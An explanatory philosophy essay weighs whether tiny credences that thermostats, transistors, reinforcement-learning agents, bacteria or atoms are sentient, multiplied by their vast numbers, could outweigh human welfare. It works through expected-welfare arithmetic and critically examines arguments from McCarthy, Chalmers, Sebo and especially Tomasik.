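# Tiny credences in the sentience of thermostats, processors and particles: do their numbers outweigh everything else?

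## The argument and the numbers behind it

Anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to decide which things can suffer, but there is no accepted test for this. Most people are sure about other humans and fairly sure about dogs. They disagree about insects, and almost nobody worries about thermostats. But if something almost certainly can't suffer, there is still a small chance that it can, and the world contains far more bacteria, transistors and atoms than people. If each of those things has even a minute chance of being able to suffer, multiplying that chance by their number can produce a total that outweighs every human and animal on Earth. Some writers on ethics accept that result. Others take it as proof that the reasoning contains a mistake, but disagree about where it lies.

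### The thermostat

The thermostat is the standard example in this debate. It takes in one fact about the world, compares it with a setting and acts on the difference, which is about the least that anything that perceives and acts could do. Everybody also knows how it works. Neuroscience might settle a disagreement about whether crabs feel pain, but there is nothing left to discover about how thermostats work, so people who disagree about whether they are sentient must disagree about minds.

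The thermostat example goes back to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that a simple thermostat has three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK.

McCarthy's claim was more modest than it sounds, and nothing in the thermostat passage concerns feeling. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine expresses what someone knows about its state, and that the ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, admitted that he was partly trying to provoke, and denied that the device has any opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo. Talk of belief is more useful for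 larger systems. When a stuck valve made the upstairs of his house overheat, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was.

The philosopher John Searle took the claim literally. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he said he would offer no argument against McCarthy. The paper introduced the "Chinese room" thought experiment against the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. Searle wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. Philosophers call this a reductio, the rejection of premises because they imply something absurd. He then gave something like a reason, which was that a science of the mind ought to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it can't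 do so if minds are everywhere.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not want to ascribe beliefs to telephones and light switches, only to systems that someone can best describe that way, as when a parent tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He thought a theory of belief should include thermostats, just as the numbers include 0 and 1, because a general theory has to cover its trivial cases. Searle kept telling the story. In a passage from his later book *Minds, Brains, and Science*, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy lists the three beliefs in conversation without the memo's qualifications.

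David Chalmers asked about experience rather than belief. Dan Lloyd had proposed small neural networks as models of consciousness, and Chalmers, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, asked why we should stop there and not go on to thermostats. He considered the usual proposals for what experience requires. Requiring an ability to report one's states would exclude dogs and cats. The ability to think about one's own states seemed to him a requirement for reflection, which a dog might lack and still have visual experiences. He also objected that complexity explains nothing until someone says what it is for.

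Chalmers set out the full case in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he explored the idea that experience accompanies information wherever a physical system carries it. A thermostat has three information states (heat, cool, do nothing), so on this idea it would have three experiences, simpler than seeing black, white or grey and unlike anything in human life. To make this seem less crazy, he considered progressively simpler animals. Mice make fewer perceptual distinctions than people and presumably have simpler experience, and the same goes for lizards, fish and slugs. Any particular point for experience to stop looks arbitrary, since a system with *n* elements would have no experience and one with *n* + 1 elements would have some. Baldness has no sharp boundary because the word is vague, but Chalmers found it much less plausible that there could be no fact of the matter about whether something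 has experience. Before experience disappeared, it would presumably reach some simplest form, and he suggested that the most natural place to find that form is a system with equally simple perception, such as a thermostat. If thermostats have experience, then there is probably some in a rock or an electron too.

Chalmers denied that any of this proved panpsychism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and present throughout nature. The view seemed to him "very much open", and he thought it more likely than not that the key to a theory of consciousness would lie elsewhere. Even this faint support is enough for the argument about numbers, because a reader who finishes Chalmers thinking panpsychism has one chance in a thousand of being true already gives it a far higher probability than the arithmetic requires.

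### The premises

Consciousness means having any experience at all, whether or not it feels good or bad. Suffering also requires sentience, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. This pleasant or unpleasant quality is called valence. A thermostat with minimal experience and no valence would be conscious but not sentient, and Chalmers's argument, even if it succeeds, establishes only the minimal experience. The standard view ties moral standing (mattering morally for one's own sake) to the capacity to suffer, but Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that theorists dispute whether moral standing depends on sentience or consciousness, and that some authors use the two words interchangeably.

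A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Thermostats, logic gates, small learning programs and atoms are all simple systems, meaning that they have far less organisation than an insect brain. With these terms the argument runs:

1. A reasonable person has some nonzero credence that a given kind of simple system is sentient.
2. If systems of that kind are sentient, each of them has some nonzero amount of welfare at stake.
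3. There are so many of them that their number makes up for the smallness of the credence and of the welfare.
4. Welfare adds up across beings.
5. People should act on expected welfare.

It follows that people should put the simple systems ahead of all humans and animals.

If the third premise were only that such systems are very numerous, the conclusion would not follow. The product of a very large number and a very small one can be any size, so the result depends on how large and how small they are.

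Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, works from similar assumptions in discussing insects, microbes and AI systems. He supports the first by pointing out that nobody can observe another mind directly, and that some theories of consciousness, including panpsychist ones, imply that all of these beings are conscious. He accepts that the right probability for a microbe may be astronomically low, but not that it is zero. The assumption that welfare can be added up comes from classical utilitarianism, which holds that a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total. The resulting problem is most obvious for utilitarians, but Sebo expects some version of it to arise for any moral theory that includes a duty to help others or to avoid harming them.

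The fifth premise is ordinary enough in small cases. Paying one unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing a thousand is a good bargain because the expected loss is ten. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, use this case to distinguish expected value from precaution. A cautious person would sometimes pay more than the expected loss, say ten units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing five hundred. The argument about simple systems only multiplies probabilities by stakes, without adding any such caution.

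### The formula

Expected welfare is the number of beings, times the credence that they are sentient, times the welfare at stake for each if they are:

**Expected welfare = N × p × w**

It is convenient to measure *w* relative to the welfare at stake for one human over the same period, so that *w*, like *p*, equals 1 for a human. For anything else, *w* depends on its welfare capacity, which is how much good or bad it can experience at any one moment and over its lifespan. Sebo assumes that welfare capacity generally increases with brain size and lifespan, but not that anyone can calculate it from a neuron count.

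Swamping happens when the expected welfare of very numerous, very unlikely candidates exceeds that of all others together. Against 10¹⁰ humans (the present population, rounded up) a class of systems reaches break-even when N × p × w = 10¹⁰, which is to say when

**p × w = 10¹⁰ ÷ N**

The right-hand side is one divided by the number of such systems per human. If there are a billion of them for each person, each needs to count for only a billionth of a person.

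The formula can be applied to insects, whose sentience many people take seriously. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹ and imagine a panel that represents each species in proportion to its likelihood of sentience, its degree of sentience and its population. If insects have a 10 per cent chance of having one-millionth of human sentience, N × p × w is 10¹⁹ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁶, or 10¹², and the panel has about a hundred representatives of insects for every one of humans.

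Someone unsure about *w* should use its average over the possibilities, which can be very far from the best guess. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that a sentient atom would have 10⁻⁸⁰ of a human's welfare and gives the remaining 1 per cent to 10⁻⁶⁰. The average is about 10⁻⁶². With a one-in-a-million credence that atoms are sentient at all, the 10⁸⁰ atoms of the observable universe come to 10¹² human equivalents, a hundred times humanity. The best guess alone would give a millionth of one human equivalent. Allowing a little doubt about *w* therefore affects the total as much as allowing a little doubt about *p*, and is easier to do without noticing.

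### Two arguments with one product

A small probability of ordinary sentience can give the same product as the certainty of a tiny degree of it. Writers often confuse the two cases, and Sebo's names for them help to distinguish them. His "rebugnant conclusion" concerns beings that each have a very small amount of welfare. It adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each, then repeatedly doubles the population while taking one unit from everybody. Eventually there is an enormous crowd with one unit each, and it has more pleasure in total than the original million people. Sebo replaces the crowd with ants. His other name, "Pascal's bugging", is for cases where the beings probably have no welfare at all. It refers to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising a vast reward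 that will almost certainly never come.

If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that 10²² transistors each feel as much as a human does, the expected total is 10¹³ human equivalents. The total is the same if each transistor certainly has a billionth of a human's welfare. But a policy that helped transistors would almost certainly do no good in the first case, while in the second it would certainly do an immense amount of good, spread across them in tiny portions.

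Large numbers don't make this gamble any safer. Transistors are alike in every respect that could matter, so presumably all of them are sentient or none are, and a single one-in-a-billion chance covers the whole class. If each transistor had its own separate chance, about 10¹³ of them would almost surely be sentient and the gamble would average out the way an insurer's does, but nobody has that in mind.

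The objection to letting minute probabilities drive decisions applies to a small chance of full-strength suffering, but not to tiny welfare that is certain. Only the latter is open to the objection that countless trivial harms shouldn't outweigh one grave harm. A third objection is to the idea of tiny degrees. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette argues that Chalmers relies on the wrong kind of information, the kind engineers count in bits, and that this leads to an absurd scale on which things are more or less conscious. He argues that dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in quality and are not different numbers. He may be right about consciousness without undermining *w*, since a mild ache and a severe one seem to differ in amount even for a creature that is equally awake during both.

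In practice, most people are unsure about both *p* and *w*, as in the insect panel, so both kinds of objection partly apply.

### Break-even values

The largest figures come from an essay by Brian Tomasik, a writer focused on reducing suffering, on his website Reducing Suffering. He counts roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, against 10³⁰ bacteria, 10¹⁹ insects and 10¹⁰ humans on Earth, and observes that hydrogen would contain more suffering than humanity if one atom had even 10⁻⁷⁰ times the sentience of a person. His claim is about degree of sentience, but the same threshold applies to any combination of *p* and *w*. Tomasik adds that the comparison depends on what the humans are experiencing, since a person in great pain counts for orders of magnitude more than a person with an itch.

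A trillion transistors per human is a reasonable working estimate, since an advanced processor has tens of billions and memory chips have more. The table uses an assumed figure of one thermostat per human.

| Class | Number (N) | Number per human | Break-even p × w | Equally unlikely run of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 1 | none |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 30 |
| Transistors | 10²² | 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 40 |
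| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 66 |
| Hydrogen atoms, observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 233 |

The last column sets *w* to 1, so that the break-even value is purely a probability, and gives the number of fair coin tosses that would all land heads with that probability.

The first row shows that thermostats are not a practical worry. To match humanity, each thermostat would have to matter as much as a person, with certainty. Including those in refrigerators, ovens and car engines might give ten per person, but each would still have to count for a tenth of a human, and no one in this debate proposes a figure close to that. With 10¹¹ thermostats, a one-in-a-thousand credence and a thousandth of a human's welfare each, the total is 100,000 human equivalents, which is the population of a fair-sized town and far too few to outweigh humanity.

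The thermostat is therefore useful for testing the first two premises, but swamping requires something smaller and far more common, such as transistors. A person who sees a one-in-a-million chance that a transistor has a millionth of a human's welfare is exactly at break-even, which is 10⁻¹². Logic gates are fewer, since engineers build each from a few transistors, but even if there were a hundred times fewer, their break-even would be 10⁻¹⁰. For bacteria, a one-in-a-billion chance of a billionth of a human's welfare is a hundred times the break-even value.

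The break-even is higher for outweighing animals as well as humans, though not by much on this scale. If insects come to 10¹² human equivalents, as in the panel example, the break-even rises to about 10⁻¹⁰ for transistors, 10⁻¹⁸ for bacteria and 10⁻⁶⁸ for atoms.

The count of 10⁸⁰ atoms includes matter that nobody will ever reach; the Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, which gives a break-even of 10⁻⁴⁰. A more serious problem is that people cannot make meaningful judgements about numbers this small. Atoms outweigh humanity ten to one if the product is 10⁻⁶⁹ and are outweighed by the same margin if it is 10⁻⁷¹, yet no evidence anyone could describe would favour one figure over the other. Those who believe atoms matter can reply that they don't need such precision, because any credence a person would actually write down, such as one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion, puts the product far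 above break-even unless *w* is correspondingly tiny.

### Where the positions part

Bullet-biters accept all five premises, along with the implication that others find absurd. Those who give a thermostat a credence of exactly zero deny the first premise, as do those who think a system needs a minimum of internal organisation to be a candidate for sentience. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* reaches a similar denial by treating consciousness as an adaptation to the problems of living, which rules it out for most non-living things. Anyone sure that the simplest experience would be neutral, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, also denies the first premise, because a system with only neutral experience would be conscious but not sentient. The second premise is hard to deny on its own, since a being that can feel good or bad has some welfare at stake almost by definition. People who expect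 welfare to fall steeply as systems get simpler deny the third, because *w* may shrink faster than *N* grows. Critics of aggregation, who reject the idea that many tiny harms can sum to a great one, deny the fourth. Defenders of a probability cutoff deny the fifth, because they think people may ignore possibilities whose probability is below a stated level. A sceptic about helping can accept all five and still deny that any available action would change the total.

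People who treat the conclusion as a reductio hold that at least one premise is false, often before they know which one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, writing about insects and AI systems, agree that certain familiar principles would demote humanity, but they disagree about how to respond. One is tempted to accept the demotion, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

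## The case for giving simple programs and learning agents a little weight

The most detailed argument for caring about simple systems concerns programs that learn from reward and punishment. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argued that these programs, including the ones graduate students were then running on their laptops, deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. He based this on the view that sentience comes in degrees and that such programs have a tiny degree of it, rather than on a small chance that they suffer.

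### A mouse in three squares

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The programmer assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens, rather than spelling out what the program should do. At each step the program, or agent, is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Over time it comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward.

Consider a simulated mouse in a row of three squares, with cheese in the third. The state is the square it occupies, and the actions are a step left and a step right. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step gives 0. For each of the first two squares the program stores an estimate, V, of the reward still to come from there. Both estimates start at 0. After each step it works out how far the result differed from what it had estimated:

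**δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)**

Here *r* is the reward, *s* is the square the mouse has left, *s′* is the square it has entered, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, say 0.9. The result, δ, is the temporal-difference error. The program adds a fraction of δ, say half, to V(*s*), and becomes more likely to repeat the step if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

At first the mouse wanders and every error is 0. When it steps onto the cheese, it gets a reward of 1 where the estimate was 0, so δ is 1 and the estimate for the second square rises to 0.5. If it walks straight to the cheese on the next run, stepping into the second square gives a δ of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), although no reward has arrived yet, and reaching the cheese gives a δ of only 0.5. After many runs the estimates settle at 0.9 and 1, and the errors disappear. If someone then takes the cheese away, the step onto the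 empty square gives a δ of −1.

### What makes the agent "barely sentient"

Tomasik claims that a mind's sentience depends on the number and complexity of the operations it runs that bear on its wellbeing. He argues that reinforcement learning agents run simplified versions of some of the operations that bear on wellbeing in animals, and concludes that these agents matter slightly.

The evidence for the resemblance is that bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely track a quantity like δ. Once an animal has learned that food follows a signal, the burst comes with the signal and not with the food, much as the mouse's error moved back from the cheese to the square before it.

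Tomasik argues that reward gives an agent goals, so that things can go better or worse for it. Resemblance to people isn't enough, since calculators can add too and people don't worry about their welfare. He thinks that if anything in the program corresponds to pleasure, it is probably the reward, *r*, rather than the prediction error, δ, because people enjoy eating food more than predicting it. He also finds crude counterparts of memory, risk assessment and awareness in some agents, and a rudimentary sharing of information between parts of the program, though these agents lack most of what even an insect's brain does. He compares sentience to a symphony, which continues when one instrument is missing, and concludes that agents with even a few simple algorithms like an animal's are "at least barely sentient".

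He guesses that each update in a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more than an update in a learning program, and admits that he made the number up. But a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes to make one, so he estimates that the learning programs on a student's laptop matter roughly as much as one insect. Because insects vastly outnumber such laptops, he ranks insects far ahead of programs.

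Thermostats don't learn, so the case for giving them weight needs a further argument. Tomasik points out that a learning agent could be trained until it behaved exactly like a thermostat. He also imagines an elderly woman who can no longer learn from reward but still lives by what she has already learned. He would still care about her a great deal, so he doubts that learning is essential. Her case shows that a mind can do without learning when it has much else in it, which leaves open whether a device with almost nothing else in it has a mind. Tomasik also notes that she would presumably keep the systems that mark experiences as good or bad, which a set of fixed rules lacks.

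### A category without a sharp edge

The case depends mostly on the claim that sentience comes in degrees. Tomasik holds that minds are only physical processes, because a separate mental ingredient would explain nothing that physics doesn't. He infers that "conscious" is a category people sort processes into, just as "table" is a category they sort objects into. They judge by many features at once, such as whether something learns, has a brain or can describe its inner life, and a dog counts as conscious even though it lacks the last. He compares this to the way people see faces in clouds and toast, even when the nose is missing.

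He describes a program with a variable called "mood" to show that no single feature marks the boundary. The program checks the variable and smiles if the value is "happy" or cries if it is "sad". It consults its own internal state, which some people think is the essence of consciousness, but it only follows an if-then rule. He also argues that if sentience had switched on at some point in evolution, two wholly unconscious parents would have had a child who grew up fully conscious, although brains change very little in one generation.

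Tomasik accepts the view that Chalmers found implausible, that "sentient" is vague in the way "bald" is. In *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he writes that consciousness is "an attribution we make", so people decide how much of it to see in a process. He says he gives a game character less weight than a human only because of a "prejudice" in favour of complex and intelligent things.

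To justify a weight above zero, Tomasik has to judge that even a faint resemblance to an animal's mind counts for something. By his own account, people can reject that judgement without getting any fact wrong. The vagueness of sentience isn't enough on its own. Baldness comes in degrees, but a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. Likewise, someone could agree that sentience has no sharp boundary and still place the mouse well outside it.

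### A weight instead of a probability

In the formula N × p × w, someone who thinks there is a hidden fact about the mouse makes *p* small. A gradualist can set *p* to 1 and make *w* small instead, because after reading the mouse's code they are unsure only of how much to care. A probability cutoff therefore doesn't exclude such agents on the gradualist view.

People who think consciousness is all-or-nothing can replace Tomasik's degree of sentience with a probability and reach a similar conclusion for now. The conclusions could differ later, because someone who thinks there is a hidden fact about whether the programs are conscious might learn that they feel nothing, which would reduce the total to zero. No such discovery could settle the matter for a gradualist, who already knows what the programs do.

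Treating the number as a chosen weight also makes swamping easier to avoid. If goal-directed behaviour doesn't require learning, Tomasik sees traces of it in the software that plans database searches and even in a protein folding into its lowest-energy shape. He adds that the weights can be so tiny that the practical consequences may not be drastic. But if people choose the weights after seeing the totals, the multiplication doesn't affect their conclusion. The sum can guide them only if they set the weights beforehand, according to how much of an animal's mind a system has, and then accept the result.

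### Video-game characters

Tomasik's gradualism extends even to video game characters. When a friend suggested to him in 2009 that simple scripts might matter morally, he thought the idea was crazy. By early 2014 he had changed his mind, and in the Reducing Suffering essay he compares human sentience to a boulder and a game character's to a grain of sand. A Goomba in *Super Mario Bros.* is about as complicated as a bouncing ball, since it walks in one direction until it hits something and then turns round. The Hammer Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it starts to be useful to describe them as wanting something.

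The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, instead saw no moral reason to protect video-game characters, because they have no interests of their own that being shot could set back. A more specific objection is that they don't monitor their own states in the way that conscious experience requires. Tomasik grants that this matters and might lower their weight. But he compares caring only about the monitoring to caring about a manager and not the workers, because emotion also involves evaluating events, preparing to act and expressing a reaction.

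Tomasik also answers people who deny that trivial harms can add up to a grave one. Suppose pains count only if they exceed 50 on a scale of 100, and a character being killed suffers at 90 by its own standards, with a moral weight of one millionth. Applying the weight first shrinks the pain to 0.00009, which is below the threshold, so the deaths don't count however many characters there are. Tomasik applies the threshold first and then the weight, so each death counts for 0.00009 and a hundred million of them count for 9,000. He thinks of a dying character as a very simple mind in agony rather than a complex mind feeling a pinprick.

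His reason is that the Goomba would give up almost anything to avoid being killed if it could make such trade-offs. This is the weakest part of the case, because a Goomba that could make them would be a very different agent from the one in the game.

Game characters are too few to swamp other concerns. They mostly run only while somebody is playing, and a game has few sophisticated ones at a time, so their population is at most a modest multiple of the human one. Tomasik thinks silent processes that run in large numbers at high speed are more likely to cause trouble. He also looks beyond software. Searle had objected that if goals are only a way of describing behaviour, then a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth. Searle meant this as a refutation, but Tomasik accepts it, which allows for concern about atoms.

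### Proposals for measuring an agent's happiness

Tomasik's paper uses a group called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners (PETRL) as an example of a cause that would struggle to raise money. According to the EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*, the paper inspired founders including Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike and Mayank Daswani to start a real group with that name, which was most active in 2014 and 2015. In *What ever happened to PETRL?*, matthew.vandermerwe (2019) described it as primarily a website, and a reply reported that most of those involved had gone on to work on AI safety.

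The group also supported research on what would make an agent happy. Tomasik had noticed a problem with the obvious answer, which is reward. Suppose an agent balances a pole for a fixed number of steps, receiving 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it is down. Adding 2 to every reward would make them all positive without changing the best behaviour, and it would be absurd if that turned suffering into pleasure.

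Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore identified happiness with the error δ and treated reward as mere pleasure. In one of their examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her prospects have become much worse, so she is unhappy overall. The definition implies that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, like the trained mouse. Daswani and Leike tested the idea on data from a gambling game that 18,420 people had played on their phones. Its predictions correlated with reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on accumulated reward, and they called the result inconclusive.

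Other papers propose different definitions. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) equates joy and distress with the temporal difference error, and hope and fear with the anticipation of such an error. *Happiness Pursuit* (2017) defines an agent's happiness relative to the least and the most it could obtain in its environment. A survey, *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), groups the proposals by whether they use estimated value, error, reward or average reward. The proposals give different results even for the trained mouse, whose reward is 1 and error is 0 when it reaches the cheese.

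None of these measures gives a value for *w*. If a programmer multiplies every reward by ten, happiness as Daswani and Leike define it eventually grows tenfold too, although the agent faces the same problem. They conclude that only the sign of this happiness is informative when comparing agents, but the argument about numbers depends on how much the mouse's −1 matters compared with a human's bad day.

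### Is the reward felt?

The main objection is that reward is a number used to update other numbers, and nothing shows that anything feels it. Daswani and Leike deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition. Nobody thinks a spreadsheet is disappointed when sales are poor, yet one that compares last month's sales with the forecast and corrects the next forecast does much the same calculation as the mouse.

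Tomasik replies that a brain seems just as unlikely to feel anything when examined one operation at a time, since each step is only some neurons triggering others. He also denies that feeling is an extra fact beyond the organisation. These points rebut the view that a mechanism can't feel because it is a mechanism, but not the view that feeling depends on having a great deal of the right organisation, which brains have and the mouse doesn't.

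Tomasik quotes a deeper objection from Torrance, who wrote in 2000 that his own consciousness is an objective fact known to him, so anyone who fails to recognise it is making a factual mistake, not merely a moral decision. Tomasik answers that if "conscious" means "having this very experience", the word gives no information about other minds, and if it means "having something relevantly like it", we still face the fuzzy question of which similarities are relevant. This explains why it is hard to extend the word to other beings, but a person with toothache doesn't decide to classify it as pain. If there is a plain fact in that case, there may also be one about a mouse, however hard it is to discover.

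### Which agents count as digital minds

Recent attempts to count artificial minds mostly avoid this dispute through their definitions. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) looks for systems that appear to be candidates for moral concern, whether or not they feel anything. The criteria are stable goals, a consistent personality, open-ended interaction with an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system must meet several of these but need not meet them all.

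This leaves the simple agents out. Shiller says that Roomba vacuum cleaners lack the required traits and that basic industrial robots function more like tools than minds. Even AlphaStar, a reinforcement-learning system far more capable than anything Tomasik discussed, didn't create the same sense of personhood. Only the entry requirement excludes such systems, because the scoring system has no zero. Each trait gets 1, 2 or 3 points, and the score is the square of the total divided by 225, so a system with the lowest mark on every trait still counts as a ninth of a full mind. If thermostats were admitted, 10¹⁰ of them would count as about a billion minds.

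With simple agents excluded, the projection based on likely uses has a median of 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050 and a mean of 12 billion, or roughly one per person. Other definitions exclude simple agents for different reasons, or don't exclude them. Shiller reports that a 2025 survey of experts by Caviola and Saad counted only systems that have experiences, which excludes the mouse unless it feels something. Carlsmith's 2025 estimate started from the number of basic operations that computers perform. Dividing that by the number a mind is thought to need gives a count of minds, which depends on how simple a mind the chosen number allows for.

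Tomasik's weights allow a rough estimate of what the excluded agents would add. Shiller estimates that a year's output of AI chips can perform about 10²² operations per second. If a laptop in 2014 managed 10¹¹, those chips equal a hundred billion laptops. By Tomasik's guess, they would count as a hundred billion insects if they all ran simple learning agents, or one for every hundred million real insects. If each of these insect equivalents has a 10 per cent chance of a millionth of human sentience, as in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's panel, their expected sentience equals that of ten thousand people.

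## The case for counting suffering in fundamental physics

On these figures, there are too few simple learning programs to outweigh humanity, but there may be enough atoms to do so. Tomasik makes the case for atoms in his Reducing Suffering essay, the source of the count of 10⁸⁰ atoms. He was sceptical at first but came to accept that fundamental physical events, such as collisions between particles, might together deserve great moral weight. He calls his arguments weak and says he is exploring the idea without committing to it.

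### How the idea arose

Tomasik first read about panpsychism in the summer of 2006, in a paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng on comparing different people's welfare. In an email responding to it, he asked whether a nonzero probability of panpsychism would significantly change expected-utility calculations. If every chunk of matter larger than a litre were conscious, he wrote, non-living consciousness would exceed living consciousness by many orders of magnitude. He also considered the reply that the possible benefits and harms of any action cancel, because nobody knows what would make a rock better or worse off. He later decided that this reply was too quick, and suspected that he had ignored the argument because physics was too abstract to engage his empathy.

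Anders Sandberg, who studies the far future and the limits of technology, responded to the finished essay with "Somebody think of the electrons!" Sandberg told Tomasik that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had also wondered whether even an unlikely possibility of tiny consciousness in physics might dominate a utilitarian's calculations.

In 2006 Tomasik's argument was a wager on a theory he had no particular reason to believe, and anyone can invent countless wagers of that kind. During 2014 he moved to the graded view of sentience, on which a little concern for atoms follows from what he already thinks about minds. He went from a small *p* in the formula to a small *w*.

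### Numbers, sizes and speeds

The argument from sheer numbers extends beyond atoms. A hydrogen atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, while the Planck length, below which distance may stop making sense, is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Tomasik therefore regards each atom as a little world of its own. He adds that ordinary matter makes up only about 5 per cent of the mass and energy in the universe.

This makes *N* enormous but also very unclear. If the things that matter are Planck-sized cells, each atom contains about 10⁷⁵ of them, and the total for all atoms rises to 10¹⁵⁵. But many physicists think that particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space, so every electron is part of a single electron field, and there might be only a few dozen things to count. Tomasik accepts that physicists may revise their list of basic things and that it's hard to see how anyone would add up the experiences of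 a field. With people, *N* is clear because each person has one brain and one point of view. Until someone says which physical things might have a point of view, the argument from numbers is weak.

Tomasik also argues that we should expect most suffering to occur either at the smallest scale, in elementary particles, or at the largest, in a single mind as big as the multiverse. On a graph of total suffering against object size, a sloping straight line is highest at one end, and he suggests that a peak in between would require a more complex curve.

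This argument works if doubling an object's size always divides the number of such objects by one fixed factor and multiplies the welfare of each by another, because total welfare then either always rises with size or always falls. But welfare doesn't seem to follow that pattern, since a boulder isn't more sentient than a mouse. Anyone who thinks sentience depends on brains will expect a peak at the size of animals, and the general properties of curves don't show that they are wrong.

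He also suggests that ethics should cover physics because physics is the most basic description of reality. This argument is even weaker, because a field doesn't have to cover whatever is most basic. Literary critics, for example, have no duty to discuss ink, even though it is more basic than a novel's plot.

Speed might increase the weight of atoms further. If a moment of human experience lasts a tenth of a second and an atomic event takes 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, an atom goes through 10¹⁵ events in each human moment. The atoms would then match humanity if each event had 10⁻⁸⁵ of the weight of a human moment. But speed only multiplies the weight of each event, and we would need another argument to show that the events have any weight. The count of events is also doubtful, because in quantum mechanics an undisturbed atom in its lowest energy state doesn't change at all.

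### Reflexes and protons

Most of the case depends on the continuity between simple and complex processes. Tomasik compares a hand that pulls back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other because both have a positive charge. The hand's response involves vastly more machinery, but both fit the description "if a certain condition holds, withdraw." He thinks it's hard to say at what point such a process becomes too simple to matter.

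Tomasik expects people to answer that they don't care about unconscious reflexes either. They have a good reason not to, since someone with a complete spinal cord injury may pull a leg away from a pinprick without feeling anything. This suggests that the withdrawal, the part of the response that protons share, isn't itself painful.

He replies that if the burn also had many further effects in the brain, it would become "neurally famous", an idea associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and therefore more conscious. Likewise, he says, if the repulsion disturbed many neighbouring particles and left traces that physicists could later read, it would be "physically famous". But an event in the brain becomes famous by reaching memory, speech and planning, which all belong to one creature and affect what it does next, while a trace in a rock plays no such role for the protons.

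Tomasik also sees no dividing line between the complex computations of brains and the simpler ones of physics, and concludes that physics is "very unimportant but not wholly unimportant". This is his strongest argument for people who already hold the graded view, although they could still give atoms, like the simulated mouse, a weight of zero. It should not persuade anyone else. He admits that even if consciousness and physics both consist of information, it doesn't follow that physics is conscious, because only certain kinds of information may count.

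Tomasik finds further support in functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every ordinary open physical system can be interpreted as running every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Putnam thought this refuted functionalism, while Tomasik keeps functionalism and infers that simple systems have some degree of mental life. But if a rock runs every program, it runs in full both the program of a person in agony and the program of a person in bliss, so the theorem doesn't support giving the rock only a tiny weight.

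Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far the parts of a system form a unified whole, gives even a hydrogen ion a score above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that some seemingly trivial calculations could score higher than a human brain, and Tomasik agrees that this suggests a flaw in the theory. The flaw may not trouble someone who multiplies probabilities, because even a small chance that the theory is right would count. The theory can therefore raise *p*, but it does little to support a view that depends on *w*.

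### The expanding circle

Over the centuries, many people have extended moral concern from their families and tribes to strangers, other races, women and animals. The philosopher Peter Singer called this the expanding circle. Tomasik asks where it will end and points out that earlier generations were confident about limits that now look like prejudice.

The precedent is a good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but it isn't evidence about electrons. The people and animals whom others excluded showed signs of suffering all along. The circle has also shrunk at times. Tomasik cites animism, the belief that natural objects have spirits, as a sign that people in many cultures find minds throughout nature plausible, but many societies stopped seeing minds in rivers and storms after learning more about them.

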